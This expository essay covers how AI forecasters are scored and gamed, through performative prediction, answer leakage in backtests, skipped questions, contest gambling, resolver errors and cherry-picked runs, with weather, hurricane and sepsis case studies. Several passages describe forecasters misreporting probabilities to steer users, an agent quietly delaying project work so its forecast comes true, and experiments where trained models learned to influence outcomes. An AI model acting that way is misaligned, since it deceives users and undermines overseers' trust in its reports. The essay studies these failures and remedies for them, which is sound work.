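Even when both conditions hold, an ordinary scoring rule can reward lies. In a medical version of an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, surgery gives a patient a 50% chance of recovery and a drug gives 25%. The patient will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the patient chooses surgery and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives surgery 20% and keeps the drug at 25%, the patient chooses the drug. The expected score is then 0.1875, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The false forecast for surgery is never scored, because the patient doesn't have surgery.

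The forecast for the chosen treatment stays accurate in this example, but that is not guaranteed. An accurate forecast might always lead some patients to the treatment whose outcome is harder to predict, while a false one leads them to the other. The forecaster then gains by misreporting the forecast that the scorer will check. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule rewards accuracy for every way users might respond.

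They offer two solutions. One applies when the scorer knows how users value the outcomes and that they will choose whichever option the forecast makes look best. The forecaster's score is then the user's benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose recovery is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). An honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one who lies about surgery expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125, or about 0.41. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in benefit between any two choices, or the forecaster could again score higher by steering the patient. This method suits a single hospital decision better than a public forecast whose readers want different things.

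The other solution removes the reward for easy events by subtracting an estimate of the event's uncertainty. If n patients receive the same forecast p and make the same choice, and a fraction r of them recover, their score is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is (q − p)², where q is the true chance of recovery. Every accurate forecast therefore has an expected score of zero, however uncertain the event is. In the weaker of the earlier Brier examples, the best report is now 70%. In the bank example, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected score of zero.

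This seems the more practical solution for a hospital with many similar patients. The scorer doesn't need to know what the patients want, but it does need at least two outcomes for each choice after the same forecast, so it can't score a forecast of a single election or bank run. It also doesn't penalize the lie about surgery. A forecaster that steers every patient to the drug and correctly forecasts the drug's outcomes still has an expected score of zero.

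The hospital can penalize that lie only if some patients have surgery anyway. If it chooses treatments partly at random, it can divide each score by the probability of choosing the treatment the patient received, much as a scorer can reweight biopsy results. The lie then makes the expected score 0.09 worse. Hudson objects that people can't credibly promise to take a terrible option, even with a small probability.

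### Keeping some forecasts secret

A scorer can also prevent the forecast from affecting the event. The forecaster answers every question, but the scorer keeps a random 5% of the answers secret until the event has resolved and scores only those. Because nobody reads these forecasts beforehand, they can't influence the outcome, and an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on AI oracles (systems that only answer questions) followed the same general idea of forecasting a world that the answer can't affect.

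A model trained only on forecasts that nobody sees can be wrong once its forecasts are published. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if nobody sees a forecast, and a chance of 0.56 + 0.2p if the public sees a forecast of p. Training will lead the model to forecast 60%, but publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 68%. For a flood warning, people may want to know the risk if no forecast is published. Someone deciding whether to keep money in a bank needs to know the risk that the bank will fail once everyone has read the forecast.

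Scoring only hidden forecasts also takes more questions. Distinguishing a forecast of 70% from one of 80% took about 660 outcomes, so a service that hides 5% of its answers would need about 13,200 questions to get that many hidden ones. The forecaster must also be unable to tell which answers will stay secret, since otherwise the scoring gives it no incentive to be accurate in the ones that people read. Some forecasts are too valuable to hide. For example, few hospitals would withhold a forecast that a patient has a high risk of a heart attack just to collect better data.

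A cluster randomized trial is a more acceptable version for hospitals. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics can use the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. In the radiotherapy example, 45% of patients survive where doctors use the model and 55% where they don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. It measures the effect of using the model, so it would reveal the harm that didn't show up in the model's discrimination and Brier score.

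Without a trial, developers can give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this approach and says that cases are especially useful when doctors had no AI forecast or treated a patient despite a forecast of a poor outcome. This leaves less data, and patients treated despite such a forecast may differ from the rest, since their doctors presumably had reasons to ignore it.

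### Audits and rival forecasters

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers punishing forecasters for misreporting. If the event's true chance moves towards the forecast, as in the Brier examples, and the expected penalty is m times the squared distance between the report p and the accurate forecast p*, the best report is

p = p* + a(2p* − 1) / (2m + 2 − 4a),

as long as this lies between 0 and 100% and the denominator is positive. Here a is the strength of the influence, 0.2 or 0.4 in the earlier table. To reduce the exaggeration to 1 point, m must be 3.4 for the weaker influence and 7.8 for the stronger one. Chan proves that no penalty of this kind removes the exaggeration completely while the forecaster also earns a strictly proper score. Paying a fixed amount and relying only on the audit would remove it.

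An economist whose employer can demand to see the calculations might well respond to the threat of a penalty for misreporting. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer can subtract it from a model's reward during training, but has to know how far the report was from the accurate forecast, and a scorer who knew the accurate forecast wouldn't need the forecaster. Audits may still catch gross misreporting, but reporting 77% instead of 70% is easy to defend.

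Hudson's proposal needs no auditor. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose a patient goes by the higher forecast for each treatment, and two forecasters both give surgery a false 20% chance of success and the drug an accurate 25%. The patient chooses the drug, the forecasters are equally accurate, and each scores zero. If one of them switches to an honest 50% for surgery, the patient chooses surgery. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34 (lower is better), so the honest forecaster gains 0.09. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the patient towards a treatment whose outcome is easy to predict, because that helps both forecasters equally.

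Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this competition, the user makes the best choice and all the forecasters are honest about it. Forecasts for the options the user rejects may still be false. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition guarantees the best choice and honesty about it, so developers are unlikely to achieve that guarantee by accident.

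The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and can change its answer while the others keep theirs. Two copies of a model that always changed their answers together would score zero whatever they predicted. Hudson's experiments avoid this by adjusting each forecast while holding the other fixed.

### When the forecaster can also act

All these remedies deal with cases where people read a published forecast and respond to it. An AI agent with access to email, money or a company's computers may also be able to make its forecast come true through its own actions.

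Suppose an agent forecasts whether a project will miss its deadline. The chance is 70%, but the agent could raise it to 90% by quietly delaying some work. If the agent forecasts 70% and does nothing, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it forecasts 90% and causes the delay, its expected score is 0.09.

The second forecast is perfectly accurate, so subtracting the event's uncertainty doesn't expose it, and an audit of the stated probability would find nothing wrong. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because the agent knows what it said. Competition can make things worse. If a rival honestly forecasts the 70% chance the project would have had without sabotage, the saboteur's expected score is better by 0.04. It is safer to score the forecaster only on events it can't affect.

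### Evidence from trained models

Ordinary training on past events gives a model no direct reward for influencing outcomes, since they are already fixed. Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to influence them in deployment. It might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores. A model trained only on history might behave differently once it detects that its forecasts affect events. Developers or markets might also keep the models that score best in deployment, including those that do so by influencing outcomes.

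Experiments support the last of these concerns, at least for very small models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a simple program predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never made such predictions.

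Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, even though only the method of selection had changed and not the score. A company that tries several forecasters on real users and keeps the one with the best live record selects in a somewhat similar way.

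Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that other programs benefited from each false prediction, nearly eliminated the behaviour. This method didn't work well in a simulation of a news recommender, which affects its users by choosing what they see. There, population-based training made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, and users' interests also changed faster and further. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a system acting to make its own predictions come true, although the researchers built the simulation so that showing an article would change users' interests.

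Hudson trained small networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who then chose among them. The training deliberately included the forecasts' effect on that choice. The networks became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate across all eight, and the user's benefit stopped growing. With competitive scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. When networks had already learned to influence the user's choice, competitive scoring removed that behaviour, in one version faster than training without the incentive to influence the choice.

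In a related test, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six large language model agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods in a simulated market. The agents were told that their earnings depended on accuracy and that higher forecasts increased demand. To set the current price, the simulation added 3 to the average forecast for the next period and divided the sum by 1.05. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's underlying value. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so even a forecast far above the underlying value produces a price close to the forecast.

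Some of the 15 models tested settled on the underlying value, while others produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. In mixed groups, some advanced models that had kept to the underlying value began to follow trends when the others did. This could earn them more but also make prices more volatile.

This shows that rewarding accuracy doesn't keep the forecasts of a group of language models close to the underlying value. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, because each forecast moved the current price while the agent's earnings depended on a later price. Following a trend may also have been the best way to predict what the other agents would do. None of these experiments shows a deployed forecaster misreporting a probability, or taking another action, to make an event easier to predict.

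## Raising the score without forecasting better

Even a forecaster that can't influence events, game a proxy score or please its users may be able to raise its score without forecasting better. It might see the answer in advance, skip the hard questions, take risks to finish first or learn the habits of whoever records the outcomes. The company behind it can also publish only the forecaster's best results.

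### Web pages that give away the answer

Developers who backtest a forecaster (test it on past events) often rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later information, but these filters often fail. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 Metaculus questions, with Google's filter set to the day each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one of the roughly 100 pages they collected revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, it was 55%.

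Many pages change after publication. A missile database from 2017 passed a filter with a 2021 cutoff even though its owners had since added launches up to 2023. Old articles can carry sidebars with new headlines, and a page can display the wrong date. A page can also reveal an outcome by not mentioning an event. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was none by 2024.

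El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked the answer. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave away the answer, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

In finance, a leak of a few hours can make a losing trading rule look profitable. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date made the rule appear to earn 0.32% per trade. Using the actual publication times turned that gain into a loss of 0.07% per trade, mainly because 178 of the headlines had appeared after the market closed.

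The usual defence is a second language model that reads each page and removes anything too recent. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 61 old questions. With unrestricted web search, four of the models scored between 60 and 69 out of 100. The filter lowered all five scores by 25 to 37 points.

This filter is given the right answer, so it can also remove legitimate evidence that happens to support that answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) note in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that it blocked an award forecast published two days before the nominations. They give their own filter neither the question nor the answer, and they supplement the web with an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date.

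The archive also helps with leaks through search rankings, which no page filter can catch. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's virology institute. Even if all the pages are old, the search engine ranks them using what people found important later. Wang and colleagues rank archived pages using only the text of documents from before the forecast date.

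Some leakage gets through even careful filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) estimates that about 1.5% of the search results that pass its four layers of protection still leak. If a model reads 20 results per question and leaks are independent, about 26% of questions will have at least one. But many leaks may do little harm. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), removing every question that a leak detector flagged changed the Brier score by no more than 0.001, although the detector missed some leaks.

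### Questions that give away the answer

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can deduce from the question's inclusion that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and 10% in another had this fault. Evaluators can remove it by including only questions whose scheduled dates have passed, as Lehmann recommends for early resolutions.

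Forecasters can also guess answers from the wording of questions written from later news reports. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. A small language model from 2021, trained on questions of this kind and given no news, chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time. Developers can avoid this problem by writing questions only from articles published before the forecast.

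### Outcomes the model remembers

Comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, is a common but unreliable way to check whether it remembers outcomes from that text. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have remembered an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, probably because a model's background knowledge becomes outdated.

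A model's knowledge goes stale gradually, but its memory of outcomes stops at its training cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden drop in performance there. They found that GPT-5.5's Brier score advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time was 0.078 larger in the three months before its cutoff than in the three months after. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

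A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. If a model without that memory would give 40% to an event that happened, its Brier score would be 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of what perfect memory would produce.

The best way to test a backtest is to compare its scores with live ones. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on three financial tasks, where a perfect score is 1. With ordinary search, backtest and live scores differed by 0.120 on average. Excluding pages dated after the forecast reduced the gap to 0.062, and adding a language-model filter reduced it to 0.029. Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between filtered backtest scores and live scores, but their 11 data points come from only five systems.

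### Skipping the hard questions

A forecaster that chooses which questions to answer can improve its average score by choosing easy ones. Suppose half the questions on a list are about events with a 5% chance of happening, a quarter are about events with a 30% chance, and a quarter are about events with a 70% chance. System A knows each event's probability and answers every question. System B gives 10% to the 5% events and skips the rest, because it can't tell the 30% events from the 70% events. A baseline forecaster gives 5% to the 5% events and 50% to all the others.

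| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score on the questions it answered | 0.129 | 0.050 |
| Expected Brier score with 50% entered for skipped questions | 0.129 | 0.150 |
| Improvement on the baseline's Brier score, averaged over the whole list | +0.020 | −0.001 |

System B has less information about every question, but it looks much better until the scorer accounts for the questions it skipped. The simplest remedy is to require every competitor to answer every question on a fixed list, provided that no competitor chooses the questions.

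If the scorer can't force an answer, it can enter a default forecast, such as 50% or the base rate. Skipping a question is then the same as giving the default, so under a strictly proper rule it never beats an honest answer. Alternatively, the scorer can measure each forecast against a baseline, as Zhang and Stadie do with the crowd's forecast, and count a skipped question as zero. The average must include skipped questions, because a system could otherwise raise its score by answering only where the baseline is weakest. The baseline must also be as recent as the forecast, or a system can gain by waiting for news.

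Models can also skip questions for reasons unrelated to their scores. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer a small number of questions, mostly about politics, and were scored only on the ones they answered. Even a few refusals, if concentrated in one subject, could favour or hurt a model in a close comparison.

### Playing for first place

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when a forecaster wants the best expected score, but in a contest with a single prize, a forecaster wants to beat everyone else. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. Suppose Ann believes the chance of rain is 80%, Ben believes it is 90%, and whoever has the better Brier score wins.

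If both report honestly, Ben wins if it rains and Ann wins if it stays dry, which Ann thinks has a 20% chance. If Ann instead reports a 91% chance of rain, Ann wins if it rains. This worsens Ann's expected Brier score by 0.11², or about 0.012, but raises Ann's chance of the prize from 20% to 80%. Ben then has a reason to report more than 91%, and both forecasts can rise almost to 100%.

Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, modelled both the games and what his rivals were likely to submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

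Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem if their outcomes share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* imagines a hidden coin toss that gives every later event either a two-thirds or a one-third chance. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and averages a log score of −0.69. One gambler always says 67% and another always says 33%. The one who guessed the toss correctly averages −0.64 and the other −0.87. With enough questions, one of the gamblers almost always gets the best score. A presidential election could similarly affect a year of political questions, so a company that tests many models and releases the top scorer may pick one that gambled and got lucky. Testing the models over several periods with different forecast dates makes this less likely.

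Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only a few possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. With n forecasters and one event, each wins with probability

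(1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / n.

These probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can change the others' scores by changing their own report. Each forecaster therefore has the best chance of winning when they minimise their own expected Brier score, which they do by reporting what they believe. If Ben reports 90%, Ann expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 80%, and 48.5% if she reports 100%.

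In a single lottery, the worse forecaster wins almost as often as the better one. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. If one forecaster correctly gives 70% to every event and another gives 80%, picking the better one with 95% confidence takes about 230 events by comparing the Brier scores of their honest forecasts, but about 27,000 by lottery. The method also assumes that learning one outcome wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, so it doesn't cover questions that all depend on the same election.

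A developer can usually avoid creating an incentive to gamble by not holding a contest, but a training method that rewarded only the best of several answers to each question would create the same incentive.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Large question sets need automatic resolvers, which are usually language models that search the web and record what happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) resolved 1,499 questions with three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and a tiebreaker built on Claude Opus 4.5. An expert checked 100 of the results by hand and found four errors. The resolver had recorded two wrong outcomes and answered two questions it should have annulled (withdrawn without an outcome). The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language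 Model Forecasters* cites a rate of 1 to 5% for another automatic resolver.

Annulment matters because even careful question writers leave ambiguities. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of theirs needed to be annulled. On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source.

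Suppose a resolver reverses a fraction η of outcomes at random. An event with probability q is then recorded as a yes with probability q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η, and a proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for stating that probability instead of q. If η is 2%, an event with a true chance of 0.1% has a 2.1% chance of being recorded as a yes. About 95% of the yeses recorded for such events would be mistakes.

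| Forecast for an event with a 0.1% chance | Brier score, no errors | Brier score, 2% errors | Log score, no errors | Log score, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0209 | −0.008 | −0.146 |
| 2.1% | 0.0014 | 0.0205 | −0.025 | −0.102 |

Errors in the recorded outcomes make the honest forecast score worse under both rules, but the log score gives a much stronger incentive to report a different probability. The same problem occurs in reverse for forecasts near 100%. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a forecaster who believes 50% still does best by reporting 50%. A developer who wants trustworthy forecasts of rare disasters therefore needs either very accurate outcome records or good estimates of the error rates. If the error rates are known, the correction used in surrogate scoring removes the bias.

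A resolver's mistakes often follow a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose the resolver records "no" for 10% of the local events that happened, because it finds little coverage of them. A model trained on these outcomes will learn to answer 63% when the true chance is 70%. If the same resolver supplies the test outcomes, the model will look perfectly calibrated.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues discarded unclear cases. They argue that the resolver's remaining mistakes add noise without creating a reward that the model can exploit, because the resolver never saw the model's forecasts. This separation stops the model from persuading the resolver, which is a risk when a language model grades written answers. But the model can still learn the resolver's consistent tendencies from the rewards.

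Checking a random sample of questions by hand can expose those habits. Bosse and colleagues' expert took about 13 minutes to resolve each question manually, so checking 100 takes around 22 hours. The sample has to be random because a company that rechecks only its model's worst misses will correct the resolution errors that lowered the model's score and keep those that raised it.

### The luckiest of a hundred

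Suppose 100 forecasters know nothing about 20 independent events, each with a 50% chance of happening. For every event, each forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to say 80% or 20%. A forecast counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%.

| Forecasts right out of 20 | Chance for one forecaster | Chance for the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| At least 15 | 2.1% | 88% |
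| At least 16 | 0.6% | 45% |
| At least 17 | 0.1% | 12% |
| At least 18 | 0.02% | 2% |

On average, the best of the hundred forecasters gets between 15 and 16 of the 20 events right. With 15 right, its Brier score is 0.19, while the best expected score anyone could achieve on these events is 0.25. It also looks calibrated, since 75% of the outcomes to which it gave an 80% probability came true. Its expected score on the next 20 events is 0.34, the same as everyone else's.

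A company that ran all 100 systems and advertised only this one could truthfully say that a single guesser would do so well only about 2% of the time. A cautious scorer divides the usual 5% threshold by 100 to allow for the 100 attempts, and so requires 18 right answers instead of 15. The scorer can do this only if the company reveals how many systems it ran.

The attempts can all come from one model. In Wang's stock-market backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a developer could make a model look much better by running it several times and publishing the best run. Wang also split each return into the part explained by exposure to the market and to investing styles, and the remainder, called alpha, which might reflect skill. None of the 91 runs had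 a statistically significant alpha.

An operator can also create a perfect record by sending different forecasts to different people. For example, it can tell half of 1,024 users that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeat this with only the users who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one user has seen ten correct forecasts.

An honest company can rule out these tricks by publishing every system's forecasts, with dates, before the outcomes are known. A buyer who has only an advertised record can ignore it and score the forecasts the product makes from then on.

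## How weather, medical and financial forecasters are scored in practice

A weather service can score a forecast within days against records that anyone can check. A hospital may wait months for an outcome that its own treatment has changed. A trading firm gets new outcomes every day, but they are mostly due to luck.

| | Weather | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon outcomes come | Hours to weeks | Hours or days for sepsis, years for cancer screening | A day for trading losses, years for loan defaults |
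| How many there are | Thousands of places every day, but few hurricanes | Thousands of patients per hospital, far fewer with the disease | About 250 trading days a year, with very few large losses |
| Whether forecasts affect them | No | Often, through treatment | Sometimes, through trading and lending |
| Who keeps the score | Public weather centres | Developers, hospitals and outside researchers | Banks, under regulators' rules, and fund managers |
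| What the user sees of it | Published scores, for those who look | Usually an alert, with no local record | Past returns, or a chart in a bank's annual report |

### Training a weather model on its score

An ensemble is a set of simulated futures. If it rains in 35 of 50 simulations, the forecast is a 70% chance of rain. Developers used to train AI weather models on squared error, which rewards a single best guess. They now train ensembles on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature.

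To do this, they need a version of the CRPS that works with a handful of simulations. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how Google DeepMind trains its model FGN with only two. If these give temperatures x₁ and x₂, and the real temperature is y, the score is

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2.

Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score the further the simulations are from the outcome, and the second lowers it the more they differ from one another. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 18 or 22 degrees.

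| Temperatures the model draws | Average distance from the outcome | Credit for disagreement | Expected score | Expected squared error of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 or 22, equally often | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 or 24, equally often | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The CRPS gives a better score to the model whose draws match the real distribution, while squared error gives a better score to the model that always predicts 20 degrees, even though that temperature never occurs. Squared error also leads models to blur storms on weather maps, because a sharp storm forecast in slightly the wrong place scores worse than a blurred one.

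If x₁ happens to equal y, the formula's two terms cancel, and x₂ can take any value without changing the score. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) worried that this would happen more often with the rounded arithmetic that speeds up training. For the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), they mixed 95% of this score with 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which gives less credit for disagreement between simulations. If one of two simulations is perfect and the other is 40 degrees off, the mixed score is half a degree instead of zero.

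A model trained on the CRPS one place at a time can produce unrealistic maps, because it could get the chance of rain right in two neighbouring towns and still simulate rain in them independently. FGN mostly avoids this because all the randomness in each step of a simulation comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe together. Its CRPS for 2023 was 6.5% better on average than that of GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, and it also did better on averages over whole regions.

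Alet and colleagues checked FGN's calibration by dividing the spread of its ensemble by the typical error of the ensemble's average forecast. A ratio below 1 means overconfidence, and FGN's was close to 1 up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF's AI ensemble is underconfident on some variables. ECMWF's public list of known faults includes too much spread in temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, in forecasts 2 to 8 days ahead.

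The European AI system still has lower errors than the physics-based system it runs beside, by 5 to 15% for most variables at medium range, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). But the size of the lead depends on what counts as the outcome. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI ensemble can look worse than the physics-based one at short range when both are scored against ECMWF's own reconstruction of the atmosphere, but not when they are scored against weather stations and balloons. ECMWF makes that reconstruction with its physics-based system, which probably gives that system an advantage.

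### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm every six hours and scores all its forecasts after the season. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's official forecasts with DeepMind's ensemble average. The baseline forecast uses only a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. The report measures errors as distances in nautical miles.

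| Ocean and lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind | Baseline | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 191.0 | 135 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 293.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 428.8 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 41.1 | 38.7 | 149.0 | 116 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 403.7 | 49 |

The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic come from a few storms, and forecasts made six hours apart share most of their errors, so the small official lead there could easily be luck. But DeepMind's lead has continued into a second season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, its five-day track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30% below the official ones. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as accurate as the official ones,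 and a blend of models that corrects for their past biases was the most accurate.

A good score for forecasting a storm's track is little evidence of skill at forecasting its strength. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction doesn't yet apply to the ensemble.

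Official forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Model forecasts can swing from one run to the next, and Lowry explains that the centre prefers gradual changes because officials have to plan evacuations around the forecast. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, but at first its forecasts shifted far more than the official one. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, cites such shifts as one reason specialists still choose and blend the models. The centre added DeepMind's model to some of its blends in 2026.

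Each of these errors is the distance between one predicted position and one recorded position, so they don't test whether the ensemble's probabilities are right. The centre does publish a calibration check for its forecasts of the chance that a storm will form. In the Atlantic in 2025, its two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but storms formed more often than forecast when it gave a seven-day chance of 10 to 30%.

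The public mostly sees the "cone" around a storm's predicted path. The centre sizes it so that two thirds of its official forecast errors over the previous five years would fall inside. For 2026, the Atlantic cone has a radius of 200 nautical miles at five days. The cone accurately summarises past performance, but it is equally wide whether or not the models agree about a particular storm. DeepMind's model can produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm, and if those scenarios prove calibrated, they could be used to vary the cone from storm to storm.

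### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic's documentation reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold their hospital used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

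A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests one reason why early figures can make such a model look better than it is. The model's area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, a form of leakage.

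The health news site STAT reported that Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. The original model had reached hospitals without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, which was the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to go through FDA review.

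### Why calibration changes between hospitals

A model can rank patients equally well in two hospitals and be calibrated in only one. Suppose developers train it where 20% of patients have a disease, and a second hospital uses it where 10% do. If sick patients look alike in both places, and so do healthy ones, the odds in the second hospital are lower by a factor of

(0.10/0.90) / (0.20/0.80) = 0.44.

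The model then gives a 50% chance of disease to patients whose actual chance is 31%. The area under the curve is the same in both hospitals, so a hospital that checks only this figure won't notice the error.

The usual repair is to fit the equation

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p))

to local outcomes, where p is the model's forecast and q is the corrected one. In the example, a is −0.81 and b is 1. A value of b below 1 would mean that the model is overconfident and its forecasts need pulling towards the middle. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer patients than training a new model.

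Calibration can also drift within one hospital as patients, tests or record-keeping change. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of patients who triggered an Epic sepsis alert on an average day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 American hospitals. Many of those patients were very ill, but with a virus that was not in the model's training data. A hospital that recalibrates must also account for treatment, which may have changed the outcomes it is fitting, and for testing, because it observes some outcomes only in patients whom doctors chose to test.

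### Decision curves

Neither calibration nor the area under the curve shows whether doctors should use a model. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, does this by counting good and bad decisions at a chosen threshold. If doctors think it worth checking a patient whose chance of sepsis is above c, then one missed case is as bad as (1 − c)/c needless checks. The net benefit of a model is

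(true alerts − false alerts × c/(1 − c)) / number of patients.

The Michigan results correspond to 66 cases of sepsis per 1,000 stays, with 22 true alerts and 159 false ones. At a threshold of 10%, each false alert subtracts one ninth of what a true alert adds, so the net benefit is 22 − 159/9, or about 4 per 1,000 stays, which is equivalent to finding four cases with no false alerts.

| Threshold for checking a patient | Follow the alerts | Check everyone | Check no one |
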